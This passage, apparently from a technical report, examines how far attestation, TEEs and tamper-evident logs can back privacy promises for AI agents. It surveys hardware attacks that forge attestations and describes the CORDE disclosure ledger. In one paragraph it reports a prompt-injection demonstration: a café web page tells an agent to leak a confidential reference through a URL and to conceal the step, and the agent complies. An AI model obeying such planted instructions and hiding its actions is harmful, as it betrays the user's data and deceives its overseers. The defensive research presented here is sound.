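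The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts of the service for Google, including the source code of the server that receives requests and the relay that hides users' addresses. It also examined what happens when a program crashes. Operating systems often save a crashed program's memory to help engineers find the fault, and for an AI service this memory could include the clinic's email. A verifier who looked only for deliberate logging would miss this copy.

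Private AI Compute has so far erased all context when a task ends. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google announced plans to keep a user's context in encrypted cloud storage, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. For each request, the TEE would briefly decrypt this context, use it, save anything new and encrypt it again. Google presents this as a technical capability and has not yet offered it as a product feature.

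Such a service could no longer promise not to retain retrieved data, only that nobody except the user can read what it retains. The patient might consider that just as good, but her sister Ana might not, because a note about Ana's dialysis could stay in the patient's encrypted memory for years, where neither Ana nor an auditor could find it.

Meta's messaging app WhatsApp also introduced a service called Private Processing in 2025, which uses TEEs to summarise unread messages without letting Meta read them. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Confidential AI Inferencing, is for businesses that build their own applications. Bicakci describes how it runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced additions to Google Cloud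 that let business customers encrypt prompts so that only an attested inference server can read them.

The business services leave a gap for agents. An iPhone assembles the request and checks the node itself, but when a small developer's agent uses an attested model on Azure, the developer's server usually assembles the prompt and checks the attestation. The patient has to trust that the developer checked the attestation, and the developer's own traces, memory and backups are outside the TEE. To cover them, the developer would have to run the whole agent inside attested software and give the patient's device a way to check it.

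OpenAI and Anthropic have published ideas about attestation, but their public material gives customers less to check. Anthropic has described an approach to confidential inference that, according to Bicakci, adds guarantees that prompts and outputs stay private. Tetali, at OpenAI, has argued for attestation. Customers of both companies still appear to depend mainly on contract terms and on control of their own storage and keys.

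### From known code to "not retained"

The rule a phone applies when it checks a PCC node is short. If B is the program on the server, m(B) is its measurement and L is the set of measurements in the transparency log, then the phone accepts B when:

the attestation is valid and m(B) ∈ L.

This rule does not cover what B does with an email. A program that saved every prompt to a disk would also have a measurement, and the phone would accept it if Apple had entered it in the log. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* calls this evidence identity attestation, because it establishes only which exact code is running. Evidence about what the code means would be semantic attestation.

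*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, makes the same point about deletion. A node has to read a request to answer it, so it could store every request it receives. No cryptographic protocol can force it to delete them, so deletion depends on the node's software.

A matching measurement alone is therefore not enough to support the claim "not retained." The hardware must isolate the program as its makers describe, and the program must not be able to run code that the measurement leaves out. Someone must also have read the program and found no way for the email to leave the node or remain there after the response, except in the answer and whatever the task requires the agent to send. Attestation links the program that person read to the one that handled the patient's email.

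This link is valuable because verifying noninterference requires reasoning about every possible run, which someone can do by reading the code but not by examining a single trace. It also does more to expose a breach than a written retention schedule does. On PCC, an engineer who wanted to export prompts would need either a flaw in the existing software or a new release. Apple could still break its promise through a new release, but that release would have its own measurement and a permanent log entry that researchers could later examine.

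A reader who has also examined the filters and every field that can leave the node can conclude "not logged" in much the same way. That conclusion would cover the email's content but not the size and timing data that Apple openly collects.

The attested program's purpose matters when verifying that data was "not used for training". Trail of Bits, a security company, observed in *PCC* (2024) that Apple's promise of statelessness can hold if PCC only runs models. If PCC also trained them, it would have to retain something from the data. When a node only runs a model, the email would have to leave the node before anyone could train on it, so ruling out every way for it to leave also rules out training on that copy.

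The data may also exist in other copies and travel by other routes. For instance, the patient's mail provider still has the original email. Apple also says that if a user shares device analytics, it may use privacy-preserving techniques to learn about overall trends, including trends in the content that Apple Intelligence processes, in order to improve its features. It says it does not collect individual users' content, but an attestation from a PCC node is not evidence about that safeguard.

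A flaw published in July 2026 shows how important it is to read the code. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, examined the program that sets up a PCC node as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the program unpacked downloaded files without checking where they would end up, so an attacker who controlled the node's configuration could write files almost anywhere on it. One function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty in the source code Apple had published. Selmanaj used the flaw to send a node's telemetry (its reports on its own operation) to a server he controlled. Apple paid him $150,000, as Amir (2026) also reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*.

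The phone's comparison of measurements could not have revealed this flaw, because the faulty code was part of the approved software. Selmanaj found it because Apple had published the code and the tools for running it, which would not have been available to him for an ordinary AI service. But Apple's own reviewers had let an empty validation function into a system built for outside inspection, so opening software to researchers doesn't mean that someone has checked each part of it.

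### Who can read the code, and when

Apple must add a release's measurement to the log before phones will trust the release, but it can publish the software later. It promises to do so within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. If Apple logged a release on 1 October, outsiders might not be able to inspect the software until 30 December. A patient who used PCC in that period might have sent the clinic's email to a program that nobody outside Apple had seen.

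The log entry is still useful during the wait because it identifies one exact program. If Apple published a cleaned-up version in December, researchers would notice that it didn't match the entry. This may deter Apple from including something it would later have to explain, but it can't protect an email that a faulty release has already exposed.

Apple publishes mainly binaries, the machine code that processors run, and releases source code only for selected security components. A researcher reading a binary sees only numbered instructions and has to reconstruct their purpose without the function names, such as "delete request", that source code might contain. Source code is much easier to read, but the reader then needs to confirm that it produces the binary whose measurement is in the log.

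Apple has tried to make the work easier with its Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can send the software requests, modify it and follow what it does. For example, a researcher could give it an invented email about a patient called Ana, then search the virtual machine for copies after the response. Such a test covers only the situations the researcher thought to try, and the boot process and the core of the operating system differ slightly from those on a real node. For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple has also promised access to live nodes in a research mode.

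Even with these tools, few people have the skill and time to examine a whole operating system, and they have to re-examine the changed parts with every release. Apple pays for important findings. When it opened the programme in 2024, it offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that ran an attacker's own code with full permissions, and up to $50,000 for an accidental disclosure caused by faulty deployment or configuration. These rewards attract people who look for flaws, but nobody earns one for reading a whole release and finding none, which is the result that would support the "not retained" claim.

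The patient can do much less. Her iPhone can export a report of the requests it sent to PCC, and she can check the releases involved against the log. The report would show her which software handled the clinic's email, but she would have to rely on researchers to know what that software does. Ana doesn't even have this report, because the request came from her sister's phone.

Many AI companies would refuse to publish their server software because it contains trade secrets. For these companies, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a method in which an audit checks the secret code for a stated property, and cryptography ties the result to the hash that clients see in the attestation. A public ledger could then record the result alongside other reviews of the software. With this method, the patient's phone could require proof that an audit had found no code for saving prompts to disk, without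 anyone publishing the program. The protection would depend on which property the auditors chose. An audit that checked only for disk writes would approve a program that sent Ana's diagnosis to another server.

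## How attestation has been broken, and what it leaves out

Attestation works only if the chip keeps the machine's owner out of the TEE's memory and keeps its own signing key secret. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeated these protections with cheap equipment. In each, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. The interposer can observe or alter the data passing between them.

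### The memory attacks of 2025

The interposer used in the Battering RAM attack cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with colleagues at the University of Birmingham. It passes data normally until the attacker switches it on, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack works on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and breaks both Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a program, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolates a whole virtual machine.

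WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the traffic. The Hacker News reported that it recovered an attestation key from an SGX machine that still had fully trusted status. Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A developer at the blockchain company Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes and WireTap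 under 45.

On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies a server's attestation keys. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX reports containing any measurement they chose, without running anything in a TEE. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes that program's secrets but does not let an attacker forge AMD's attestations.

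The stolen Intel key also let Chuang and colleagues pass Nvidia's checks. A GPU's report covers only the GPU, so the client relies on software in the processor's TEE to confirm that the GPU belongs to the same machine. With a forged Intel report, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a front end for language models, which passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection. If the patient's agent had relied on these checks, it would have encrypted the clinic's email for a server whose owner could read it.

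### Why the encryption leaks

None of these attacks breaks the encryption algorithm itself. The weakness, as Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains, is that current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. If K is the key, a the physical address and x the data, the memory module receives:

c = E(K, a, x)

While the encryption key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An observer who can't decrypt the block can still tell when it reappears. Suppose one block of memory holds only "yes" or "no", depending on whether an email mentions an illness. Once the observer has learned which encrypted block goes with "yes", the encryption no longer hides the answer. Longer text has too many possible values for this to work well, but some cryptographic computations read repeatedly from a small table, and the pattern of repeats can reveal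 the computation's key.

The remedy is to add a value n that changes with every write:

c = E(K, a, n, x)

Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this. But the processor has to keep track of n for every block, and Intel dropped the feature from the server versions when it raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to as much as a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors, so those servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

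### New attacks in 2026

The changing value would also let the processor recognise out-of-date data. Without it, an old block from the same address decrypts just as correctly as a new one. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in September, that exploits this gap. Its interposer costs $159 in parts, takes minutes to install and runs at full DDR5 speed. It drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading the old contents.

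In DDRop, researchers started their own virtual machine on Intel TDX and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signed a report containing the false measurement. The signature is genuine and no key has leaked, whereas in TEE.fail the attacker signs forged reports with a stolen key, which Intel could revoke if it learned of the theft.

TDX has an optional mode that attaches a short check code to each block of memory. According to Intel (2026), the code is computed from the encrypted data, a value derived from the address, some status bits and a secret key. None of these records when the processor wrote the block, so an old block still matches its old code. De Meulemeester and colleagues conclude that this mode would protect other customers' virtual machines from their attack, but that an attacker could still forge the measurement of the attacker's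 own machine. In the default mode, an attacker could also switch a victim's machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and then restore the original settings. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes this as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read from it.

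Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines) can misdirect the memory traffic of AMD's security processor during start-up. The start-up checks pass even though the processor has not set up a table that protects the virtual machines' memory. The attacker can then read that memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. TEEs are supposed to prevent both kinds of attack. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with firmware updates, and clients can then refuse servers that still run the old version.

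A fix for the physical attacks is further away. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one, since it would require a new memory encryption engine. Intel plans to drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The additions the article describes are protected connections to other devices and cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, neither of which would stop an interposer on the memory. In November 2026 AMD announced chips designed to resist physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but they belong to its Versal line, not the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP.

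### When the party being checked owns the machine

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by pointing out that their TEEs were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, adds that the design depends on whoever hosts the hardware not attacking it physically. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) disagreed with excluding physical attacks, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

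The manufacturers' position is reasonable when the party that made the promise doesn't hold the machine. If a small developer rents an attested server from a large cloud company, the developer can't enter the data centre to attach an interposer. The patient has to trust the cloud company to keep the server physically secure, but she gets real evidence about the developer.

Attestation works much less well when an AI company runs the model on its own servers, because the company being checked is also the trusted host in the design. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, relies partly on an AMD-based TEE in Google's own data centres. AMD's assurance does not cover an attack by a Google technician with an interposer. Against such an attack, the patient can rely only on Google's word and internal controls.

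Those controls still offer some protection. The Ritual developer points out in the essay that an attacker inside a large data centre would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, install it on a live server and retrieve the results. Several people would probably know, and any of them could report it. A large company is therefore unlikely to copy emails routinely by fitting interposers to thousands of servers. But to forge attestations, a company would need to extract a key from only one server. It could then use that key to vouch for ordinary servers, unless clients also checked which machine the key came from.

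De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government among the ways an interposer could reach a server. A government might not need an interposer, because according to the essay on permissionless TEEs, a secret legal demand could make the cloud company collect data at the network connections and firmware it controls, outside the encrypted memory. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on Google's confidential computing before joining Apple. She thinks the technology's purpose is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and that removing the host from the trusted parties is the wrong goal.

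### Defences against forged attestations

Apple's extended cloud service requires two independent roots of trust for sensitive components, but the Nvidia case shows how two signatures can still fail together. Nvidia's signature was genuine, but the evidence that the GPU belonged to that server came from software attested only by Intel's key. A second root helps only if it identifies the same machine without relying on the first. To protect against DDRop, it would also have to measure the software independently, because Intel's report contained the false measurement.

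An inventory of approved machines deals with stolen keys more directly. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a group of servers signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor. The client's rule from Apple's system, which accepts a program B if its measurement m(B) is in the log L, then gains a third condition. If d is the processor's identifier and I is the organisation's inventory, the client accepts B when:

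the attestation is valid, m(B) ∈ L and d ∈ I.

An attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server fails the last test, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. But Sakurai's design assumes that nobody can physically attack the organisation's machines. The organisation's signature on the inventory does not help the patient if she suspects the organisation itself.

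The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to solve this by having independent organisations maintain the inventory together. Its members can inspect a machine in person before a majority votes to add it. That gives the patient evidence from someone other than the owner, but an inspection cannot show whether someone fitted an interposer afterwards. Repeating the inspections for thousands of servers is also expensive.

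Proof of location is a related defence. The Ritual developer compared the main cloud companies and found that Microsoft's attestations included a signature showing that the machine was in its cloud, but Google's TDX attestations did not. So anyone could run Google's published firmware on a genuine Intel server at home and get an attestation that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes binding each attestation to a separate security chip, called a TPM, certified by the cloud company. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had security flaws too and that reading one takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

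A client needs to know which machine it is connected to, even when every attestation report is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems. Sakurai argues that an inventory would make such a diversion harmless, because the data could reach only another guarded machine running the same approved software.

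The last defence is to limit what an attacker can decrypt after compromising one machine. The blockchain system Secret used one master key for the whole network and kept a copy in the TEE of every participating computer. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking a single node. In Apple's design, by contrast, each server can decrypt only a small share of the requests, so an attacker would have to compromise most of the servers to read most people's requests.

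SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap researchers instead suggested having a single, better-protected machine supply the master key to all the others. The key would be easier to guard, but every machine that received it could still leak it.

### Data that leaves without an attack

Even flawless hardware protects the clinic's email only while it is inside the TEE. The agent's messages to the clinic and other outside services leave the TEE, and so do web searches such as "parking near dialysis unit". Encryption protects these messages in transit, but the recipients have to read them and can keep them. The server's owner can't read an encrypted message but can usually see where and when it is sent, and a connection to a kidney clinic is revealing in itself.

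Reading the code helps less here than it did for logging. A researcher can confirm that a program has no function for saving prompts, but can't find an agent's search queries in the code beforehand, because a language model writes them while it runs, based on what it has just read. A developer could put a filter inside the TEE, such as the gateway that Zhu and Wang designed to check each tool call against the user's request. The measurement would then cover the filter too, so the patient's device could confirm that every outgoing message had to pass through it. The filter would still have the same difficulties with paraphrases and vague requests as it would outside a TEE.

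A second gap exists when the attested program isn't the one that runs the model. Suppose a company puts its chat server in a TEE, publishes the code and passes each prompt on to an ordinary inference provider. The attestation is valid and the company can truthfully advertise it, but the provider receives the clinic's email as readable text and may log it for 30 days. The patient's device can rule this out only if the attested program sends text only to servers that pass their own attestation check, and each of those servers follows the same rule.

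If the client accepts any version that the operator has signed, without checking a transparency log, the operator could add logging in an update and the agent would send emails to the new version without a warning. Some changes don't appear in the measurement. A virtual machine receives tables from its host that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the operating system runs with access to protected memory. The Ritual developer found that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer could not tell whether the host had altered them. On Microsoft's cloud, the TDX launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, and customers can't confirm that the running version matches the source code Microsoft has published.

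Finally, the approved program may contain a mistake, as the program that sets up Apple's nodes did. For example, a programmer might write an error handler for testing that copies failed requests into crash reports, then forget to remove it. If the clinic's booking system returned an unexpected reply, the email and the line about Ana could end up in an engineer's inbox, even though every measurement matched.

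### Which copies of the email attestation covers

How much attestation covers depends on what runs inside the TEE. The table compares two arrangements for the appointment, assuming that nobody has broken the hardware and that someone competent has read the code. In the first, the developer's agent runs on an ordinary server and uses an attested model. In the second, the whole agent runs in attested software that the patient's device checks.

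| Copy of the clinic's email | Only the model is attested | The whole agent is attested |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's prompt cache and abuse-monitoring logs | Yes, if the attested code controls them | Yes, if the attested code controls them |
| Router's copy | Only if the agent encrypts the prompt for the model's server | Only if the agent encrypts the prompt for the model's server |
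| Agent's memory, traces and their backups | No | Yes, if the keys never leave attested software or the patient's devices |
| Search index built in advance | No | Only if the indexing software is attested too |
| Details sent to the clinic, calendar or map service | No | What the agent may send, but not what the recipient keeps |
| Original in the mailbox | No | No |
| Training set | Only for text taken from a covered copy | Only for text taken from a covered copy |

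## Tamper-evident logs, and the data they themselves keep

Even when the whole agent runs in attested software, it has to send some details to the clinic, a calendar or a map service. If the developer logs these messages, the patient can check afterwards which details went where. But the developer could edit the log before showing it to her. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable.

The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, computes the hash as:

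hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the content of entry i. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. However, a developer with full access could change the entry and then recompute the rest of the chain. The patient can detect this only if someone else has kept a copy of a later hash.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Checking a hash chain requires recomputing it from the start, which is slow for a large log. A Merkle tree allows checks in far fewer steps. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes one for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

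Suppose a log has seven entries, d0 to d6. The operator hashes each entry to get h0 to h6, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

- h01 = H(h0, h1), h23 = H(h2, h3) and h45 = H(h4, h5)
- h0123 = H(h01, h23) and h456 = H(h45, h6)
- root = H(h0123, h456)

The operator signs and publishes the root. Suppose d3 records the message to the clinic. The operator can prove to the patient that d3 is in the log by giving her an inclusion proof, which here consists of just three hashes, h2, h01 and h456. She hashes d3 to get h3, combines it with h2 to get h23, combines that with h01 to get h0123, and combines that with h456. If the result equals the signed root, d3 is in the log.

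Each step up the tree covers about twice as many entries, so the proof grows much more slowly than the log. Thirty steps cover 2³⁰ entries, or just over a billion. At one 32-byte hash per step, the proof for one entry in a log of that size is 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. If the patient saved the root when the log had four entries, she has h0123. The operator now sends her h456, and she checks that h0123 and h456 combine to give the new root. If they do, the first four entries are unchanged.

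### Split views and witnesses

Even with these proofs, an operator could present a split view by keeping two logs, showing the patient one that omits a message and an auditor another that includes it. Each log would pass every check. In a rollback, the operator presents an old version of the log that predates an entry it wants to hide. Laurie and colleagues concede that an operator can get around their checks by showing different clients different views of the log.

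One remedy is to use independent witnesses. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes this for a public directory of encryption keys. Each witness stores only the latest signed root it has seen. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. Users accept a root only if at least two of three named witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of the three witnesses overlap, so a split view would require at least one witness to sign both versions, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

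Witness signatures also include a timestamp, so a client can reject a root that is too old. Valsorda first published the directory's monitoring tool without this check and added it later.

A broken proof isn't always a sign of dishonesty. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four of the fatal cases, the operator had signed inconsistent summaries of the same log. Most of the causes Ayer lists are technical, such as unsuitable storage, and he attributes two failures to cosmic rays.

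### Events that never reach the log

Witnesses check that a log has only grown, but they can't know what the operator left out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity (nobody has altered the recorded entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). In one of Zhao's invented cases, the signed, hash-chained log of a firm's agent lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway shows four such emails.

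Zhao proves that no amount of signing can close this gap. Suppose a person must approve every email the agent sends. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails. In another, it also sends an unapproved one and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

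In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers had introduced, while a log kept outside the program flagged all of them.

A log can refute a claim much more easily than support one. If an authentic entry records that someone exported the clinic's email to a training set, the claim "not used for training" is false, but the claim could also be false without such an entry. To support it, a verifier would need a second record, written by someone else, that would show any violation. A mail gateway can provide one for emails because every email has to pass through it. But when a provider's engineer copies a file from one internal disk to another, the file may not pass through anything that an outsider controls.

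Storing log hashes on a blockchain doesn't help show that a log is complete either. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes such a system, claims only to prove that a record existed and has not changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal.

Logs can also lose events by accident. In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes summarised a file without recording in the customer's audit log that it had opened the file. A user could make this happen on purpose, but it also happened by chance. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft fixed the fault in August but did not plan to tell customers that their earlier logs might be incomplete. The website certificate issuer Certainly found in its annual audit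 that 5,868 certificates from April 2026 lacked some or all of their expected log entries. Almost all of these certificates came from a load test that had overwhelmed the logging system.

### CORDE's rule of recording before sending

Software inside a TEE can serve as the independent writer that Zhao's proof requires if it controls every way data can leave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system built on this idea. Under its "confine or declare" rule, a user's data and anything derived from it, including summaries and search queries, stay inside the TEE by default. They may leave only after the system has written the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log that the user can read.

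CORDE has two services in separate TEEs. The inference service runs the agent and its model, and the ledger service keeps the log. When the agent wants to contact the clinic, four things happen in order:

1. The inference service sends the ledger a declaration with the message, the recipient and the reason.
2. The ledger adds the declaration to its permanent history.
3. The ledger confirms that it has done so.
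4. The inference service sends the message.

If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the message isn't sent. The program's code helps enforce this order by wrapping the user's data in a type that the sending functions don't accept. Only a successful declaration produces a type they accept, and it works once and only for the declared recipient. A separate tool checks the agent's code for other ways the data could leave, such as being written to a file.

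A provider could still try a split view by running two genuine ledgers, one to receive the declarations and an empty one to show the patient. Both would run approved software, so both would pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by having each ledger internally generate a key pair that serves as its identity. An inference server is tied to one ledger's public key for as long as it runs. The patient's device checks that key before sending the email and later uses it to verify the records.

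Saved conversations need a further safeguard, because another server might reopen them while the patient is offline. The ledger holds their decryption key and releases it only to approved inference servers tied to that ledger.

To read her records, the patient sends the ledger a nonce, as in remote attestation. The ledger returns the nonce in a signed message that also gives n, the number of declarations made for her so far. She then checks that she has a valid record for every position from 1 to n, which reveals any missing record. The nonce lets her detect a reused reply.

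Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent retrieves. A user gave the agent a confidential support reference, told it not to send the reference to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained instructions for the agent to "verify" itself by opening an address that included the reference, and not to mention this step. The agent obeyed, and its answer gave only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the log contained the full address, including the reference.

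The user could then ask the provider to investigate without revealing the reference. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the TEE, traced the leak to the web page and wrote a report that left out the reference. The report had to go through the log before the provider received it.

The researchers measured how much time declarations add on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, so the percentage increase would be larger with a faster model. All 13,402 tool requests that reached the simulated services matched a declaration. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks with or without declarations, which the researchers attribute to their choice of model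 and set-up.

CORDE's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The TEE hardware has to resist the machine's owner, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that current hardware often doesn't. Someone competent has to review the code, including parts that the researchers simply trust, such as the software that runs the model. The provider has to care about its reputation, since it could declare encrypted text that only it can read, or let the ledger crash and lose the records. The patient would see an error after a crash but could not tell whether the crash was an accident.

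The researchers also exclude what recipients do with the data. The log can show that the clinic's booking system received Ana's diagnosis, but not whether that system kept it. CORDE does not support the claim "not retained" for the provider either, because encrypted storage that only the inference service can open does not count as disclosure.

The stated reason may be less useful than it sounds. In the café example, the logged reason was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit almost any message, so the patient would have to judge from the contents whether the message served her task. Ana couldn't even do that, because only the user whose request produced the data can read the declarations about it.

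### Proof of the right computation

Some methods use cryptographic proofs to show that a provider ran the model it advertised. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, run the advertised model at reduced numerical precision or bill for words the model never produced.

The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to one model without revealing that model. For every response, it also records and commits to the scores the model used to choose each word. An auditor sends questions while posing as an ordinary user, then asks the provider to prove how far the recorded scores were from those of the advertised model. Rounding causes small differences, but substituting a cheaper model causes much larger ones.

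The auditor does not have to check every response. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check has only a 1% chance of catching a response that involved cheating. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider is:

N = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

A large service may answer billions of requests a day, but recording the scores adds little work. In tests on four models, it reduced the number of responses the servers could produce by about 1% or less.

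A provider that passes this test could still have copied the clinic's email. The proof shows that the advertised model produced this response from this prompt, and saving the prompt to a disk doesn't change the model, the prompt or the response. Guo and colleagues also assume a provider that cheats to cut its costs or raise its bills, so they don't set out to address secret copying.

The method also creates new data to protect. The provider has to keep up to about a kilobyte of values for each token until the period for requesting an audit ends, and those values are enough to reproduce the model's choices. A 300-token reply that mentions Ana could leave about 300 kilobytes of data from which someone could reconstruct the reply.

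### Keeping evidence without keeping the email

CORDE's log has a worse version of the same problem because it stores the exact text of every message, so that the patient can check what left the TEE. If the agent wrongly sends the clinic's whole email to a map service, the log will contain another copy of Ana's diagnosis, and its design makes that copy hard to remove. Spain's AEPD gave a similar warning about agents' activity logs. Developers can reduce the conflict in several ways, but each gives up some evidence or some privacy.

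The developer could log a hash of the email instead of its text. An auditor who later obtains the email from the patient can hash it and confirm that it matches the log. But a hash protects only text that is hard to guess. If a hashed field contains one of 100,000 possible diagnosis codes, anyone with the log could hash all of them on a laptop in about a second and see which one matches. Valsorda rejected plain hashes of email addresses for his directory for this reason.

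Adding a secret random number r to the message m before hashing makes guessing impractical:

c = Hash(m, r)

The developer gives r to an auditor when necessary and destroys it when the evidence is no longer needed. Valsorda's directory uses a related method in which only the operator can compute the hash of an address, but anyone can check the result. If a user asks for deletion, the entry stays in the log and the operator stops computing the hash for that address, but someone who saved an earlier result can still find the user's old entries.

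Redaction removes sensitive words before they reach the log. It is the best option for Ana if the software recognises those words, but detectors such as the one in AudAgent miss much of the personal data. Redaction also destroys evidence, because an auditor who sees "[removed] will drive" can't tell whether the agent sent the diagnosis to the map service.

Encryption keeps the text available for a limited time. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event, and the operator can reveal one event to an auditor without revealing the rest. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents when the retention period ends. It keeps the entry, with its hash and the decision it records, and logs the erasure. The chain can still be verified because it was built from hashes of the contents. But if those are plain hashes of short, guessable fields, someone could still recover the fields.

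Another design encrypts each entry with its own key and destroys the key on schedule, which makes the entry and any backups of it unreadable. This works well against people who seek the data after that. A court order like the one OpenAI received in 2025, or the sale of a bankrupt company, would yield only scrambled text for entries whose keys were already destroyed. The design protects much less against a dishonest developer, who could have copied the key or the text first, so trusting it means accepting another negative claim, that no copy exists.

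Short retention is the simplest method and the easiest to explain to users, but it limits investigations. If Ana receives an advertisement for kidney patients' meals five weeks after the appointment, and the log was kept for only 30 days, investigators can't use it to check whether the email was the source.

How much a log has to hold depends on the claim it has to test. Zhao recommends fixing the claim and the rule for deciding it before collecting records, then keeping only the fields the rule needs. An auditor can check that the agent contacted only the clinic by using recipients and times, without any message text. But checking that no message mentioned Ana's illness requires reading the messages. Software inside a TEE could read them, erase them and keep only a signed result, much as CORDE's second agent investigated the café leak without giving the provider the secret. The auditor would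 then have to trust the software's result, because the messages would be gone.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The law will require some operators to keep logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

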